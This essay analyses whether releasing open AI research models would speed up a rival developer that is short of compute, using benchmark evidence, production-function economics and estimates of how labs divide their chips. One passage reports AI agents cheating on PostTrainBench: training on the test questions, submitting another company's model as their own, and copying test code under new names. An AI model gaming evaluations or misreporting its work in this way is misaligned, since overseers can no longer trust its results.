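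Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems and have released much of the material so that other experts can judge it. They did not test any open models. But K3 and GLM-5.2 are roughly level with Opus 4.8 on post-training, which is easier, so they are unlikely to do much better than Opus 4.8 does on open-ended questions.

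Some AI-written papers have fared better with reviewers who did not know their origin. Kirgis and colleagues mention *AI Scientist-v2*, whose developers submitted three generated manuscripts to a conference workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at the main ACL conference, a language research venue, though people helped prepare the manuscript. These systems took on more of the research process than PostTrainBench requires. But a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and review is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. An occasional acceptance shows that an agent can sometimes produce publishable work, but a rival relying on automated labor would need to know how often it does.

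### Judging results

The agents in the Kirgis experiment sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and no review recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents needed to run better experiments or start again, but they mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Models may therefore be better at criticising research than at deciding what to do about the criticism.

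Agents also sometimes cheat. Rank and colleagues used a language model to check the runs for cheating, and it raised 23 flags across five agents. MiniMax M2.5, an open model, put all 448 questions of a science test into the training data ten times. Kimi K2.5, also open, failed to train a working model and submitted Alibaba's official version as its own. The closed Opus 4.6 scored highest overall but also had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. In one case it copied functions from the test and renamed them but kept their logic. The checker may have missed some cheating and flagged some runs wrongly.

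This behavior makes automated research less valuable to a rival, because someone has to check the results. Benchmark organisers can keep the final test separate, but in a real project the agent often helps choose the measure of success, and a false result may go unnoticed until the laboratory has used scarce compute on it.

A compute-constrained rival, however, has skilled staff by definition. They could choose the questions and judge the results while the models did the engineering. If a fraction *s* of the staff's time goes to work that a model can take over completely, and everything else stays the same, then

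speed-up in the staff's output = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

If coding and debugging took up 60% of the staff's time, agents that did all of it would let them complete 2.5 times as many projects. If it took up 30%, they could complete about 1.4 times as many. These are upper limits, because people would still do the remaining work at the old speed, and checking the agents' output would reduce the gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit, warning that human labor could become a bottleneck if agents lack, for example, research taste.

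The first premise, that released models will do a substantial share of AI research, is therefore already partly true if "research" includes engineering. It is much weaker if the models have to complete a whole project on their own, from question to conclusion.

### What the closed laboratories report

Anthropic and OpenAI have published measures of how much research their models do within the companies. These measures suggest what open models might do later if they develop in the same way.

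Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the model does the work while people supervise it. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and nobody outside the company has checked the result.

If the work Claude leads freed exactly 26% of the staff's time, the formula above would give a speed-up of about 35%, not 26%. The true gain from this work could be smaller because supervision takes time, but Claude probably also helps with some of the work that people lead, which would make the overall gain larger. A model could also lead a large share of the work by doing many routine tasks, yet contribute few of the ideas that make the next model better. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces, which would be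 more relevant to the argument about rivals.

In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements, and again no one has independently checked it. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

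Both definitions leave people in charge, so they are compatible with the two rejected papers. An agent can finish a few days of clearly specified work and still fail when it has to decide what would count as an answer. Cunningham and colleagues use a much stricter standard for "R&D automatability". AI would have to make technological improvements on its own that were at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. Neither company claimed in its announcement that its models meet this standard.

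Kirgis and colleagues give another reason to be careful with company claims. In July OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. This contribution does not appear in the 81-page system card, where OpenAI describes its models' abilities and risks.

### When open models might reach the same level

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. If the same lag applied to research, an open model could do by about December 2026 what Claude did at Anthropic in August. An open "research intern" would follow in January 2027. If OpenAI met its target of an automated researcher in March 2028, an open equivalent would arrive around July 2028.

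A lag of this size is plausible for general ability. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that, on a composite of four tests, DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out. By the same measure, open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, from early 2023, until July 2024.

PostTrainBench gives a rough check on how far open models lag in research engineering. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 23.2%. K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July, scored 32.0%. An open model therefore passed Opus 4.6 within six months, or sooner if another one did so before K3. The models ran in different harnesses, so the comparison is imprecise, but the result is close enough to a four-month lag that research engineering does not seem to be a special case.

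AI researchers have underestimated progress in this kind of work before. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers, who expected that AI might be able to download and fine-tune an open model by itself as soon as 2028. By March 2026, agents were already doing this on PostTrainBench, with mixed results.

The estimate is less certain for the rest of research. A developer can train a model on tasks that a computer can grade, such as whether a program runs or a test score rises, but nobody has an automatic way to grade whether a question was worth asking. Laboratories could therefore catch up quickly on benchmarks and much more slowly on judgment. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow from broad capabilities, and consider that models may improve at certain kinds of optimization without improving at every kind of algorithmic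 research. K3, for example, keeps up with GPT-5.6 Sol at web search but not at research-level reasoning.

Leading laboratories also have training data that others lack. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a non-profit, pointed out to Transformer that their daily work produces examples of how people do AI research. Anthropic can in principle train Claude on its own engineers' code, experiment records and corrections. It can also adapt its tools to the model. The 26% figure therefore measures Claude in a workplace that suits it unusually well. An equally capable open model might do less for a rival until the rival had adapted its tools and collected its own examples.

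Epoch AI's lag measures how long open models take to match closed ones after those are released, but laboratories may use a model internally before they release it. The researchers Transformer interviewed in 2025 mostly thought that the best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. If Claude's 26% depended on models that Anthropic had not yet released, a rival would wait longer than four months for an open equivalent.

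Other evidence suggests the lag could be shorter. With the *TrainExplorer* harness, GLM-5.2 outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex without any change to the model, and 324 recorded sessions more than doubled the score of a small Qwen model. A laboratory that wanted research labor could focus on such improvements and ignore the many other things customers expect from a general model.

The second method, though, depends on access to models that are already good at research. Davidson expects that laboratories may have more reason to keep their best models private once AI does most of their research and development. If they did, open developers would lose a source of training examples. They might still build good research models, but they would have to work out for themselves much of what Gao and colleagues could copy from stronger models.

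## Whether more research labor helps when experiments are scarce

The second premise of the argument about releases is that extra researchers would speed up a developer even if it could not run many more experiments. To test this premise on its own, we can assume for now that automated researchers need no chips themselves.

### A formula for research effort

Economists use production functions to describe how inputs such as labor and machinery combine. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a common one to AI research:

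F = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

F is research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labor, whether human or automated. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labor. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well compute and labor can replace each other.

If σ is above 1, compute and labor are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of chips. At exactly 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). Effort can still grow without limit on a fixed stock of chips, but with equal weights a developer needs four times the labor to double it. Below 1 the inputs are complements, and a fixed amount of compute limits effort however much labor is added. Near 0 the scarcer input alone determines the result, just as extra drivers don't help a haulage company once every truck has one.

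Suppose the leader has one unit each of labor and compute, and the two inputs are weighted equally, so its research effort is 1. The rival has the same amount of labor but only 0.2 units of compute. A release then raises the rival's labor from 1 to 10.

| Elasticity (σ) | Rival's effort before | Rival's effort after | Gain | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.54 | 3.72 | 6.9 times | None |
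| 1 | 0.45 | 1.41 | 3.2 times | None |
| 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 2.3 times | 6.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 1.7 times | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | None | 0.22 |

The same release could therefore make the rival's research effort almost seven times as large or leave it unchanged, depending on how easily research labor can substitute for experiments. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, a value economists have estimated for US manufacturing, unlimited labor would only bring the rival up to the leader's original level.

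Effort also has to turn into better methods. Whitfill and Wu write the rate at which algorithmic efficiency, A, improves as

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here θ is a general productivity factor, and φ captures whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as methods improve. φ matters most for whether progress could accelerate by itself. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for waste when researchers work in parallel, for example by trying the same thing. If λ were 0.7, a 3.2-fold gain in effort would speed up progress only about 2.2-fold.

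### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what AI laboratories bought. If a laboratory keeps its costs as low as possible, the formula implies that

ln(K ÷ L) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff, the laboratory will raise its compute per employee by about σ%. A large σ means the laboratory can easily substitute chips and people for each other.

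The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which rises to 0.66 after allowing for errors in the underlying figures. If this estimate is right, labor and compute are strong substitutes, and a rival with few chips could gain a lot from automated researchers.

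But frontier models have grown, and an experiment may need to grow with them to be informative. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can afford:

E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

The factor x reflects how far a laboratory can scale down its experiments. If it can trust results from runs a thousandth the size of the final one, x is 1,000. Replacing raw compute with E lowers the estimate of σ to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the standard error is 0.18 (0.42 with data errors), so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is close to zero, extra labor without extra experiments would achieve almost nothing.

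The two estimates differ because compute became much cheaper while experiments became more expensive. Suppose wages stay level, the price of compute halves and the size of a final run quadruples. An experiment at a fixed fraction of frontier scale then costs twice as much. Over the period, the laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute. In the first estimate, which uses the price of a unit of compute, this looks like substitution, because they bought so much more of the cheaper input that its share of spending rose. In the second, which uses the cost of an experiment, they spent a larger share on something that was getting more expensive relative to staff, which suggests that they could not do without it.

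Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. The first has better data behind it, but adding training compute to the regression completely changed the conclusion. If raw compute were the right input, the estimate should have stayed about the same.

The estimate of 2.58 is also less stable than you would expect from its standard error. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, with a standard error of 0.67, so a value of 1 or less is quite possible. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers the estimate to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, while 2.58 is above it. Using 0.89 in the example above would cut the rival's gain from 6.9 times to 2.6. The second estimate stays close to zero or below it in every check.

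Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data are weak. Headcounts include sales and operations staff as well as researchers. Reliable wage figures exist only for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI's years as a nonprofit, so the rest come from sources such as job postings and Glassdoor. The mix of chips at each company is partly guesswork. The model also treats all labor as the same, although a laboratory may replace experiments more easily with one excellent researcher than with ten average ones. In a later paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

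### How much compute goes into experiments

Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute either. They assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report of how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024. Later estimates for that year differ greatly from the report.

According to the reports that Epoch AI used, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and recorded $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts actual research spending at $2 billion and the total for research and development at $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs for models OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million in total. Most of the $3 billion that OpenAI called training compute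 must therefore have gone to something other than these final runs.

The figure for final runs is rough. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. But even if final runs cost several times the estimate, they would be less than half of the $5 billion.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that published their accounts to list in Hong Kong. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Zhipu AI, which now trades as Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute over a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, so the pattern holds for companies with a small fraction of OpenAI's budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar ratio for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

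Some of the rest went to generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released, rather than to experiments that test research ideas. The spending figures also overstate the amount of computation used in research, because chips sit idle more often between short trials than during a long final run.

At OpenAI, the ratio of other research and development compute to final runs was about nine to one, whereas Whitfill and Wu had assumed one to three. This error would be harmless if it were the same every year, because it would only change the constant in their equation, but the ratio probably changes over time. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

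The assumption most weakens the second estimate, which finds that laboratories cannot do without near-frontier experiments. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of those experiments in the data changes only through x. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate could therefore be "badly wrong". The regression also includes training compute on both sides, so prices can explain only changes in headcount.

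### The same number of experiments, on smaller models

The second version of the model shows, as the first does not, that a rival with less compute need not be short of experiments relative to the size of its own models. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute for experiments and 10 for its final run. It can run ten experiments at the scale of its final run, or 1,000 at a hundredth of that scale. A rival with a fifth as much of each has 20 units for experiments and 2 for its final run, so it can run the same number of experiments at the same fractions of its own final run.

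In that case, the last row of the table understates the rival's starting position. With equally good staff, the rival's research effort would equal the leader's instead of being about a fifth as large. Its shortage of chips would still make its models smaller, because its final training run would use a fifth as much compute as the leader's.

A release of automated labor would still do little for the rival. If the elasticity is 0.1 and the rival has as many experiments as the leader, raising its labor from 1 to 10 adds about 8% to its effort. To increase its experiments tenfold as well, the rival would have to shrink its final run from 2 units to about 0.2. It would then do much faster research, but on much smaller models.

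The rival could instead put 10 of its 22 units into one final run, matching the leader's training compute. The remaining 12 units would be enough for little more than one full-scale experiment, while the leader would have enough for ten. This would be a reasonable choice for a laboratory that already knew what to build, so written insight from a release could help such a rival more than labor would. Denain and Wu make the related point that if most of the cost of a model is exploration, a competitor that learns what works from the leader can get a similar result for a fraction of the cost.

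Companies behind the frontier should then put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share, at 12.3%, is close to OpenAI's. It may be even lower, because the published figure covers rented compute but not the research hardware that Z.ai owns. MiniMax's figure depends a good deal on its video model, Hailuo, and falls to about 12% without Hailuo's final runs. That 12% is a lower bound, since the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. Still, if Chinese laboratories could skip most experiments by reading published work, one would expect a clearer difference.

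Released weights could also reduce the compute that some experiments need. A trial of a new post-training method starts from a base model that someone has already trained, and the release may supply one. The PostTrainBench agents needed only a single chip because they started from small base models that were already trained. Trials on a model as large as K3 would take far more chips, and testing a new architecture or data mix for pre-training (the long first stage of training) still requires training runs from scratch. The shortage of experiments is therefore likely to hold a rival back more in pre-training than in post-training.

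### Getting more from each experiment

The fullest case against a tight compute bottleneck is Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he presents as a rough research note. He writes about a leading laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, but most of his arguments also apply to a rival.

Davidson begins with estimates of σ from the rest of the economy, which sceptics had used as a guide to AI research. They range from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights and a fixed stock of compute, unlimited labor could then speed up research by at most a factor of between 2 and 100, depending on σ. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labor, Davidson thinks a maximum speedup below 10 is implausible and one below 30 doubtful. His best guess corresponds to a σ between 0.83 and 1.

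According to those conversations, researchers could get more out of the same chips by designing better experiments, running smaller ones, stopping failing runs early and making every part of the training software more efficient. A washing machine factory has no equivalent of testing an idea on a model a thousandth the size, so a manufacturing estimate of 0.7 may well be too low for AI.

Davidson also points out that economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, so using their estimates to predict the effect of a hundredfold increase in labor is a huge extrapolation. The estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganize around a new mix of inputs. A laboratory that suddenly had thousands of automated researchers might benefit little until it changed how it worked. Davidson thinks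 fast-working AI systems could make that change in days or weeks.

His argument about the quality of labor is harder to apply to a release. In a survey he cites of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a laboratory's best. Better judgment about which experiment to run next is probably the best substitute for chips, but the Kirgis experiment showed that current models are much weaker at this judgment than at engineering. For now, a release would mostly add labor for coding experiments, and a rival short of chips may already have enough of that.

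An experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe suggests that labor of this kind can quickly stop producing improvements. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. They found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, including both inference and chips. Human contributors kept finding improvements for longer, at an estimated labor cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Trials on NanoGPT are cheap, so the agents were probably limited by their ideas. However, the agents' results come from a single run, and later models may do better.

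Davidson's last argument is that a laboratory can get around the bottleneck by moving its labor to whichever kind of research depends least on experiments. The clearest example is kernel optimization, which an early version of K3 did for Moonshot. An agent can measure a new kernel's speed in moments, without training a model to see whether it works.

Such work can run into its own limits. Cunningham and colleagues note that a kernel already using half of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast. Making one part of training more efficient also matters less once that part uses little compute. If a part uses half of a run's compute, even eliminating that use would only halve the total. A rival could therefore progress quickly after a release, then return to its old pace as it ran out of research that needs few experiments.

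### Do near-frontier experiments matter?

The estimate near zero applies only if experiments have to grow with frontier training runs. Davidson gives two reasons to doubt that they do. Researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller runs. He also argues that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

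This is a good argument if progress in algorithms was steady and separate from growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to think it was not. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which improvements were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues replaced the modern components of a small Transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error.

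Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes tested, including the switch from the older LSTM architecture to the Transformer, made a 7.9-fold difference at small scale. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) brought the total to about 76, which left nearly all of the 22,000 unexplained.

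Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing progress by training the models at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from 7.9 times at one level of error to 29 times at a lower one. Extending the trend to 2023 compute levels gives an advantage of 352 times for the move from the LSTM to an early form of Transformer. A better balance between parameters and training data adds a factor of 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two improvements account for 88% of the total gain the researchers could reconstruct. That total is about 3,360 times, still well short of 22,000.

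If so, algorithmic progress looked steady partly because laboratories kept using more compute, which increased the benefit of methods they already had. Laboratories could run fewer near-frontier experiments without a visible slowdown because the gains did not depend on constant new discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at small scale, better algorithms may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold over a decade, less than the improvement in hardware.

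A rival with less compute would benefit less from scale-dependent methods and might fail to find them. The reduction in benefit would be moderate if the rival had a fifth of the leader's compute. On the trend Gundlach and colleagues fitted, the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year while training compute grows 4.1-fold. The rival would therefore get a little under 60% of the leader's advantage from switching to the Transformer. The leader's effective training compute would then be about nine times the rival's, rather than five times.

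The second loss could be worse, because a method with a large benefit at frontier scale may look unimpressive in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some useful methods even make small models worse. A rival that relied on small tests would discard these methods, and extra researchers would only speed this up. Josephson (2025) also argues, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, that compute limits discovery. In his summary, his team at the University of Chicago found that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate.

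### Can small tests reveal what works at scale?

Gundlach and colleagues provide evidence for both sides. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as K3, and they estimated the Transformer's advantage at frontier scale by extending a trend from small models. If that extrapolation is sound, a rival can do the same by testing each new method at four or five small sizes, looking for a benefit that grows with size, and reserving its larger runs for the few methods that pass. The Transformer would have been easy to spot, since it was already 7.9 times better in the smallest comparisons. If the extrapolation is not sound, small tests are less useful to a rival, but the 88% figure is also in doubt.

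The other scale-dependent improvement corrected a mistake on one of the most important decisions in training, where extrapolating from small runs had misled a leading laboratory. In 2020 OpenAI researchers used scaling laws to recommend that developers put most of their extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. Two years later DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow equally. Follow-up work traced the OpenAI result partly to the small size of the models tested. The two rules perform about equally well at that scale, and using the wrong one hurts performance only in larger models.

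Cunningham and colleagues say that Gundlach and colleagues show "conclusively" that past progress favored large scales. That seems too strong for a result based on such small models. Gundlach and colleagues say that a more thorough search for good LSTM settings might narrow the gap. But the two large improvements still account for most of the reconstructed gain when the assumed difference in the trends changes by 25% in either direction.

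To show what a strong dependence on scale would mean, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. Capability then stays at T² until the developer gets more chips. A rival with a fifth of the leader's training compute could therefore reach at most 4% of the leader's maximum on this scale, however many researchers it had.

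But they also explain the historical pattern in a way that is more favorable to a rival. Laboratories may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for anything else. A developer that expected to stay short of chips would look for methods that make the most of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Chinese laboratories have the same incentive, and their record on efficiency suggests that they respond to it. Automated researchers could help with this search, because a method meant for smaller models can be tested with smaller experiments. However, the leader could copy any such method that also worked at its own scale.

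Small improvements also often yield less together than their separate gains would suggest. If the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured for individual changes had multiplied together, the total would have been 21.7 times, but the measured total was 7.9 times. Some changes evidently fix the same problem, so a second one adds little after the first. A thousand automated researchers who each found a small improvement would probably deliver much less than the product of their results, and the rival would need further experiments to find out which combinations worked.

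More labor probably helps a rival that is short of experiments, but by much less than the estimate of 2.58 implies. That estimate ignores the growth of frontier models and is sensitive to how one measures the price of compute. With Davidson's range of 0.83 to 1, ten times the labor would produce two to three times the research effort in the example, and Davidson is among the more optimistic writers on this question. The gain could be close to nothing for research that has to happen near frontier scale, such as new architectures for pre-training. A release of automated labor would be most likely to make a difference in post-training and work on kernels.

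### An experiment that would settle it

Cunningham and colleagues propose that a laboratory give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute, then compare their progress. This would avoid the main weakness of Whitfill and Wu's data, which is that companies chose both inputs themselves while prices, model sizes and methods were changing.

The teams would have to differ greatly in how much labor they have. Under the formula with equal weights, a team that starts with one unit of each input and doubles its labor raises its research effort by 47% if σ is 2.58, 41% if it is 1 and 38% if it is 0.7. Ordinary variation between teams would hide such small differences. With ten times the labor, effort rises 4.6-fold, 3.2-fold or 2.4-fold, and a trial with enough teams could tell these apart. An elasticity near zero would be obvious with either increase, because the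 extra labor would add only a few percent.

Hiring ten times as many people for some teams would be extremely expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labor instead, which would also be closer to what a release provides. Managers could set separate limits on how many agents each team may run and how many chip-hours it may use for experiments.

The experiment would also need to vary the size of the model each team tries to improve. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute grows with training compute, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on this point. Some teams could work on methods for a model of 1 billion parameters and others for one of 100 billion, with the same labor and the same compute for trials. The laboratory would then train both models with the teams' methods and measure how much training compute each method saved.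 If extra agents helped the first group much more than the second, near-frontier experiments would be the bottleneck. If they helped both groups about equally, small tests would be enough, and a chip shortage would be a much smaller obstacle for a rival with plenty of automated labor.

A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. Their answers could show whether the elasticity is close to zero, but could hardly distinguish 0.7 from 2.58, because managers would have to guess whether the improvement would be 38% or 47%.

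## Running automated researchers on a limited stock of chips

The calculations so far have left out the chips needed to run automated researchers. The third premise is that a rival can run enough of these researchers to gain more than it loses by taking chips from experiments, training or paying customers.

### What it costs to run an agent

To run a model at normal speed, a developer has to fit its weights in the combined memory of a group of connected chips. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes at least 12 of them. Servers usually hold eight chips, which makes two servers the practical minimum. That leaves about 700 gigabytes across the 16 chips, mainly for the text that each agent is working on. K3 needs less of this space than its size suggests, because most of its layers keep only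 a fixed-size summary of earlier text.

Two servers can run many agents, since all of them share one copy of the weights and the chips generate tokens for many agents at once. Roughly:

number of agents = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

Better serving software and smaller models raise the output of each chip. A smaller model helps because each token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, or about 208 billion operations for K3.

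Prices give a rough idea of what an agent costs to run. At Moonshot's launch price of $15 per million output tokens, an agent writing 50 tokens a second without a break would cost $2.70 an hour, plus the cost of reading files and its own earlier work. Real research can cost much more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which Claude agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. They worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour, a figure that probably includes their experiments. The agents did far better than two human researchers did in a week, although the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

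At $22.50 per agent-hour, the $216 million that Z.ai spent on R&D compute in a year would buy 9.6 million agent-hours, or 4,800 working years of 2,000 hours each. MiniMax's $141 million would buy about 3,100 working years. Spending the whole budget on agents would leave neither company any compute to train its own models.

OpenAI's usage suggests a similar scale. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. In a group of 1,000 researchers with the same pattern, the heaviest 100 users would account for at least $700,000 a day and the next 400 for at least $240,000. The total over 250 working days would be at least $235 million, more than either Z.ai or MiniMax spent on all its R&D compute. Customer prices include a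 profit margin, which a rival running open weights on its own chips would not pay. Even so, a laboratory the size of either company could not match OpenAI's usage without giving up a large part of its experiments.

### Dividing 100 units of compute

An illustration with invented numbers shows how a rival might strike the balance. The rival has 1,000 human researchers and 100 units of research compute. One unit can run either experiments or 50 automated researchers, each as productive as a person. Research effort is the square root of experiments times labor, which is the production function with equal weights and an elasticity of 1. If the rival gives *a* units to agents, then

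effort = √[(100 − *a*) × (1,000 + 50*a*)] = √[50 × (100 − *a*) × (20 + *a*)]

The last two factors add up to 120, so their product is largest when both are 60. The rival should therefore give 40 units to agents and keep 60 for experiments. It then has 2,000 agents, and its effort rises from 316 to 424, or to 1.34 times its original level. If the same agents had needed no chips, effort would have risen to 1.73 times that level, so taking their chips from experiments removes more than half of the gain. If the rival gave agents 80 units, it would have 4,000 agents but only 20 units for experiments, and its effort would be back at 316.

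The result depends heavily on how many agents one unit can run.

| Agents per unit | Best split (agents / experiments) | Number of agents | Research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 / 100 | 0 | Unchanged |
| 50 | 40 / 60 | 2,000 | 1.34 times |
| 100 | 45 / 55 | 4,500 | 1.74 times |
| 250 | 48 / 52 | 12,000 | 2.60 times |
| 500 | 49 / 51 | 24,500 | 3.61 times |

If each unit of compute can run only five agents, the rival does better to spend every unit on experiments. Under this formula, agents are worth running only if the rival's whole stock could support more of them than it has human researchers, which here means more than ten per unit. This is hardest for a developer with many staff and few chips. With 50 units of compute instead of 100, the rival's gain at 50 agents per unit falls to 1.11 times, and with 20 units it disappears.

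The quality of the agents matters as much as the computing power they use. If each one did a fifth of a person's useful work, 50 agents would do the work of ten people and the rival would again gain nothing. Current agents also take up staff time. OpenAI reports that people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The result also depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.7, the rival should give agents only 26 units, and effort rises by a factor of 1.22. At 2.58, the most favorable estimate from laboratory spending, it should give them 91 units, and effort doubles.

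### When a more capable model adds nothing

The illustration assumes that agents can do every part of a researcher's job. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops this assumption and treats research as a large set of tasks, only some of which AI can do. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work a unit of compute produces. All the tasks are necessary to some degree, so abundant labor on one cannot fully make up for a shortage on another.

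If the 2,000 agents in the illustration could do only a third of the tasks, they and the rival's 1,000 people would together do the work of about 2,110 researchers instead of 3,000. This estimate uses Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for the elasticity between tasks. If the rival kept the same split of its chips, research effort would rise by a factor of only 1.13.

A more capable model would help, but only up to a point. When AI can do more tasks, the same agents have to cover all of them, and each task gets less of their time. In Tadepalli's model, extra capability stops adding to research once the share of tasks that AI can do reaches

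agents ÷ (agents + people)

with agents counted by how many people's work they do. For the rival with 2,000 agents, this limit is two thirds. If it could run only 200 agents, the limit would be a sixth, and a model that could do half of all research tasks would be no more useful to it than one that could do a sixth. Past that point the rival needs agents that are cheaper to run, so a release that was far more capable but no cheaper might add nothing to its research labor.

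Tadepalli wrote the model to study whether AI progress could keep accelerating on fixed chips and staff. Efficiency was a tighter limit than capability in 80% of simulations run under different assumptions. However, estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli modeled only inference compute and left the division of chips among inference, experiments and training to later research.

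### How laboratories divide their chips

OpenAI has moved quickly toward using agents. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch post for its July models, reports that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI did not publish the current share, which could be above the 40% in the illustration or far below it. It also cautioned that such figures alone do not measure research progress.

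OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median user's output from Codex, the company's coding agent, was 56 times higher in its research department in June 2026 than in November 2025. By mid-August, agents in the research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. That is more than the two agents per person in the illustration, though an agent may produce much less in a working day than a person does.

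Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of R&D spending that goes to inference. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research center, notes that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. Without knowing the current inference share, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has given up many experiments to run agents or has run the agents on newly added chips. The company says its compute has grown significantly since 2025, and its researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August. A rival whose stock of chips was not growing would face a harder choice between running agents and running experiments.

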